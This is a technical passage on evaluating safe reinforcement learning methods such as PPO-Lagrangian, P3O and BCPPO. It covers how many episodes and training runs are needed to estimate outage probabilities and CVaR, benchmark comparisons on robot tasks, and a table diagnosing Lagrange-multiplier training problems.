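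In *CRAX*'s experiments on a humanoid with a speed limit, every method in this part of the study except FOCOPS exceeded the limit during training, though all of them met it at the end. P3O learned faster than both Lagrangian methods on five of eight tasks, but it had the most violations during training on all but one of the tasks where any occurred. PID-Lagrangian PPO had fewer violations than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either method had any.

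On two other tasks, no method ever exceeded the limit, and neither did the final policies of ordinary PPO. If unconstrained training also meets a limit, meeting it is not evidence that a safety method works, so every comparison should include ordinary PPO.

### How many episodes to run

If the true outage probability is p, the share of outages in n independent episodes has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

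For p = 0.1 and n = 100, the standard error is 0.03, or three percentage points, and reducing it to one percentage point takes 900 episodes. A policy with a true outage probability of 13% would show ten or fewer outages in almost a quarter of 100-episode tests and so appear to meet a 10% target. A 100-episode test shows with 95% confidence that the probability is below 10% only if it contains at most four outages. A 1,000-episode test can contain about 84, so a longer test rejects fewer policies that meet the target.

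A test without any outage also doesn't show that the outage probability is zero. If each episode has an outage with probability p, the chance of no outage in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 100 and p = 2.95%, this chance is 5%, so 100 episodes without an outage are still compatible with an outage probability of about 3%.

| True outage probability | Chance of no outage in 100 episodes | Outage-free episodes needed to rule it out at 95% confidence |
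|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | 29 |
| 5% | 0.6% | 59 |
| 2% | 13% | 149 |
| 1% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 2,995 |

The fourth row also applies to quantiles. A batch of 100 episodes has a 37% chance of containing no episode with a cost above the 0.99-quantile, and when that happens, no formula for CVaR can recover the missing costs.

Estimating CVaR takes more episodes than estimating the mean, even when costs are not heavy-tailed. If costs follow an exponential distribution with mean 5, the CVaR at u = 0.95 is 20. In a test of 20 episodes, the worst 5% is a single episode. Its cost averages 18, so the CVaR estimate is too low on average, and the estimate's standard deviation is 6.3. With 1,000 episodes, the standard deviation falls to about 1. For a policy that costs 200 in 5% of episodes and nothing otherwise, the 20-episode estimate is 0 in 36% of tests and 200 in the rest.

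Published tests are often smaller than these figures would suggest. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) proposes a method for CVaR constraints but averages its trained agents' cost and reward over the last ten episodes. Ten episodes can give a rough estimate of the mean but hardly any information about the tail.

### How many training runs to compare

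Evaluating one policy before deployment requires many episodes, but comparing methods also requires many training runs, because the same method can produce a safe policy with one random seed and an unsafe one with another. Suppose four of five runs produce policies that never exceed the limit, and the fifth produces one that exceeds it in half of its episodes. The average probability of exceeding the limit is then 10%. If each policy is tested for 20 episodes, the standard error based on the variation between runs is 10 percentage points. Treating all 100 episodes as independent would wrongly give 3 points. Testing the same five policies for longer would not reduce the variation between runs.

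If the true outage probability varies between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points around an average of 10%, the standard error of the average is:

| Runs | Episodes per run | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 100 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.6 |

Doubling the number of runs from five to ten helps more here than running ten times as many episodes, but it takes more compute because each run requires training another policy.

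*CRAX* measured the effect of the number of runs by training every method 20 times on eight tasks. The 95% confidence interval for final reward and cost was, on average, ±90% of the mean with two runs, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. Further runs brought smaller gains, and on the hardest tasks the interval was still about ±30% with 20 runs. Three runs can also agree by chance, and on two tasks the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20. These figures are for averages, and a tail measure would probably need more runs.

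Results should report the worst run separately, since an average can hide it. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* gives both the lowest share of safe episodes among its ten runs and the largest violation in any episode. In its car experiment, *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* compared PPO-Lagrangian with a variant that uses a vision–language model. Over all test episodes, the variant had slightly fewer catastrophes (12.7% against 13.2%), but it was better in only four of the six pairs of runs, which is weak evidence of any improvement.

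### The 175-run comparison

Few comparisons report tail costs. Hou and colleagues did so when they tested BCPPO, their PPO variant that penalises disagreement between cost critics, against six other methods. They trained each method five times on each of five tasks, for one million steps per run and 175 runs in total. Three of the six, PPO-Lagrangian, CPO and FOCOPS, limit only the mean cost. The other three account for the tail: a PPO with CVaR-weighted cost advantages, a PPO with a quantile cost critic, and WCSAC, which assumes normally distributed costs.

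The table gives the averages for two of the tasks, with cost measured per time step and CVaR at u = 0.95. The limit was 0.65 on Push1, where a robot pushes a box, and 0.0159 on Hopper.

| Method | Push1: return | Mean cost | CVaR | Hopper: return | Mean cost | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCPPO | 0.72 | 0.098 | 0.198 | 773 | 0.012 | 0.013 |
| CVaR-weighted PPO | 0.19 | 0.128 | 0.284 | 607 | 0.008 | 0.009 |
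| Quantile-critic PPO | 0.32 | 0.143 | 0.282 | 533 | 0.010 | 0.011 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.41 | 0.435 | 1.332 | 3,498 | 0.089 | 0.099 |
| CPO | 0.31 | 0.691 | 1.464 | 2,341 | 0.013 | 0.015 |
| FOCOPS | −0.29 | 2.290 | 6.203 | 3,223 | 0.138 | 0.180 |
| WCSAC | −2.25 | 0.608 | 1.078 | 3,129 | 0.010 | 0.016 |

A policy can meet a limit on mean cost and still have high tail costs. On Push1, PPO-Lagrangian's mean cost was a third below the limit, but its CVaR was twice the limit. Across all tasks, 18 of the 175 final policies met the limit on mean cost but had a CVaR above it. The share among policies that met the mean limit is higher than 18 in 175, because many of the 175 exceeded that limit.

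Hou and colleagues claim that no other method had both a higher average return and a lower average CVaR than BCPPO on any task. This is true, but it's a weak standard for a constrained problem. On Hopper, CPO's return was three times BCPPO's, and its mean cost and CVaR were both within the limit. A designer who had chosen that limit would prefer CPO, although its return varied widely between runs. The claim holds on Hopper only because BCPPO's CVaR is 0.013 and CPO's is 0.015, a difference that doesn't matter when both are within the limit.

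Several features of the experiment limit what it can show:

- The cost is artificial. It consists of a small charge for large actions and a spike of 5 or 10 whenever the vector of the robot's observations is longer than 15. The same threshold applies to robots with very different sensors and doesn't correspond to a physical hazard. In the test episodes on Hopper, BCPPO's policies never triggered a spike, so its result there says nothing about rare disasters.
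- Each policy ran for only 20 test episodes, with deterministic actions, so its CVaR is the cost of its single worst episode. A policy that exceeds the limit in 1% of episodes has an 18% chance of doing so at least once in 20. One that exceeds it in 5% has a 36% chance of never doing so. The count of 18 policies could therefore be too high or too low.
- Hou and colleagues wrote their own versions of all three tail-aware rivals. Their WCSAC had a return of about zero on one navigation task and −195 on Ant, and they warn against generalising from these failures.
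- They did not retune the controllers of the other methods for the new cost. PPO-Lagrangian exceeded its mean limit on three tasks, by a factor of more than five on Hopper. On Ant, the limit was 3.4 and every method except WCSAC had a mean cost below 0.7, so the constraint hardly mattered.

Few of the differences are statistically reliable. Of the 30 comparisons between BCPPO and a rival on one task, only three had 95% confidence intervals that favoured BCPPO on both return and CVaR. Two of those were against WCSAC and one was against FOCOPS, and the intervals are not corrected for multiple comparisons. The experiment is much stronger evidence that mean cost can hide high tail costs than it is for any ranking of the methods.

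### Independent comparisons

*CRAX* doesn't promote a safety method of its own, and its comparison is much larger, covering eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with ten runs of 500 million steps per method and 128 test episodes per policy. The table counts how many of the 24 combinations of task and level each method is safe on, and how many it wins. A method is safe if its average cost is below 25, and it wins if it also has the highest reward among the safe methods.

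| Method | Safe | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12% | 2 |
| PPO with cost subtracted from reward | 50% | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 96% | 2 |
| PID-Lagrangian PPO | 79% | 1 |
| P3O | 71% | 8 |
| FOCOPS | 83% | 6 |

PPO-Lagrangian was the most reliable at meeting the limit but rarely achieved the highest reward. It did far better than in the comparison by Hou and colleagues, probably because its settings were tuned and it trained for 500 times as many steps. A short run mainly shows how quickly the Lagrange multiplier adjusts to the cost.

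PPO's own settings can matter more than the choice of safety method. On a block-pushing task, lowering the clipping parameter ε from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the rewards of PPO-Lagrangian, PID-Lagrangian PPO and P3O from 25–34 to about 81, and all three then overtook FOCOPS. Tuning a new method more carefully than its baselines could easily produce a gap of that size.

*SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a benchmark of industrial planning problems, also found no algorithm that was best at both reward and constraint satisfaction. One Lagrangian method traded the two off efficiently on four problems but often broke the constraints.

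These two benchmarks focus on average performance. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) tested five standard algorithms for limiting expected cost. After training, it evaluated them over complete episodes of three navigation tasks and found substantial violations in the tail. In its experiments, the benefit of a tail constraint depended on whether the policy reliably produced some episodes that were both safe and high in return. Such episodes were common with running robots but harder to produce when navigating among dense hazards. This dependence is plausible for PPO because it can only reinforce actions it has tried. If nearly every high-return episode also has a high cost, a tail penalty can do little except push the policy towards doing nothing.

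### From symptom to remedy

If a policy fails its test, the training log usually narrows down the cause.

| What the run shows | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| λ and the cost swing up and down | λ lags behind the policy | Add a proportional term, lower the integral step size, smooth the cost estimate |
| λ stays at its cap and the cost stays above the limit | The limit is unattainable, or cost and limit have different units | Train on cost alone to find the lowest attainable cost, and check the units |
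| λ stays at 0 | The limit does not bind, or the controller has wound up | Compare with ordinary PPO, and add an anti-windup rule |
| The cost critic predicts almost the same value everywhere | Too few costly episodes per batch, or interference in shared layers | Collect larger batches, rescale the cost targets, use a separate network |
| Mean cost is low but the outage probability is high | The constraint applies only to the mean | Limit a quantile or CVaR, and check that safe episodes with a good return occur |
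| KL divergence is high after updates | The learning rate or number of epochs is too high, or a jump in λ has enlarged the advantages | Stop early, lower the learning rate, normalise the combined advantage |
| Reward collapses | λ has stayed too high, the limit is too strict, or the network no longer distinguishes states | Check λ and whether action probabilities still differ between states, then relax the limit or restore an earlier copy |

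*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme oscillation of the multiplier λ, known as bang-bang control. The Lagrangian is linear in λ, so with a cost limit of 25, the λ that minimises it is 0 when the cost is 24.9 and its maximum allowed value when the cost is 25.1. Gradual updates soften this jump, but a large step size brings it back. Rewarding the policy for randomness doesn't remove it, because the Lagrangian stays linear in λ.

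PID control is the usual remedy, but results are mixed. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that it adds settings to tune, has no theoretical guarantee and often does no better than the plain multiplier update. In *CRAX*, PID control reduced violations during training, but the plain update met the limit more often at the end. PID control is therefore most useful when training itself has to be safe.

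The value loss barely reveals a constant cost critic. A better measure is the share of variance that the critic explains across visited states:

1 − Var(C − V_c) / Var(C)

C is the discounted cost that followed each state and V_c is the prediction. A constant prediction scores 0 even if it equals the correct average. A low score can also mean the costs are unpredictable, so it helps to check whether predictions rise when the robot approaches a hazard.

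A policy can lose most of its reward and still exceed the cost limit. *SB-TRPO* reports that PPO-Lagrangian often ended with poor reward, poor safety or both on hard navigation tasks. In OmniSafe's tables, PPO-Lagrangian's return on CarButton1 was 0.3, against 17.5 for ordinary PPO, and its average cost was still 55.5, more than twice the limit. On a humanoid with a speed limit, it kept 73% of PPO's return at an average cost of 5.9. The contrast suggests that the poor result on CarButton1 was due in large part to the task. Before changing the algorithm, the designer should find out whether any policy can meet the limit and still do something useful, perhaps by testing a simple hand-written controller.
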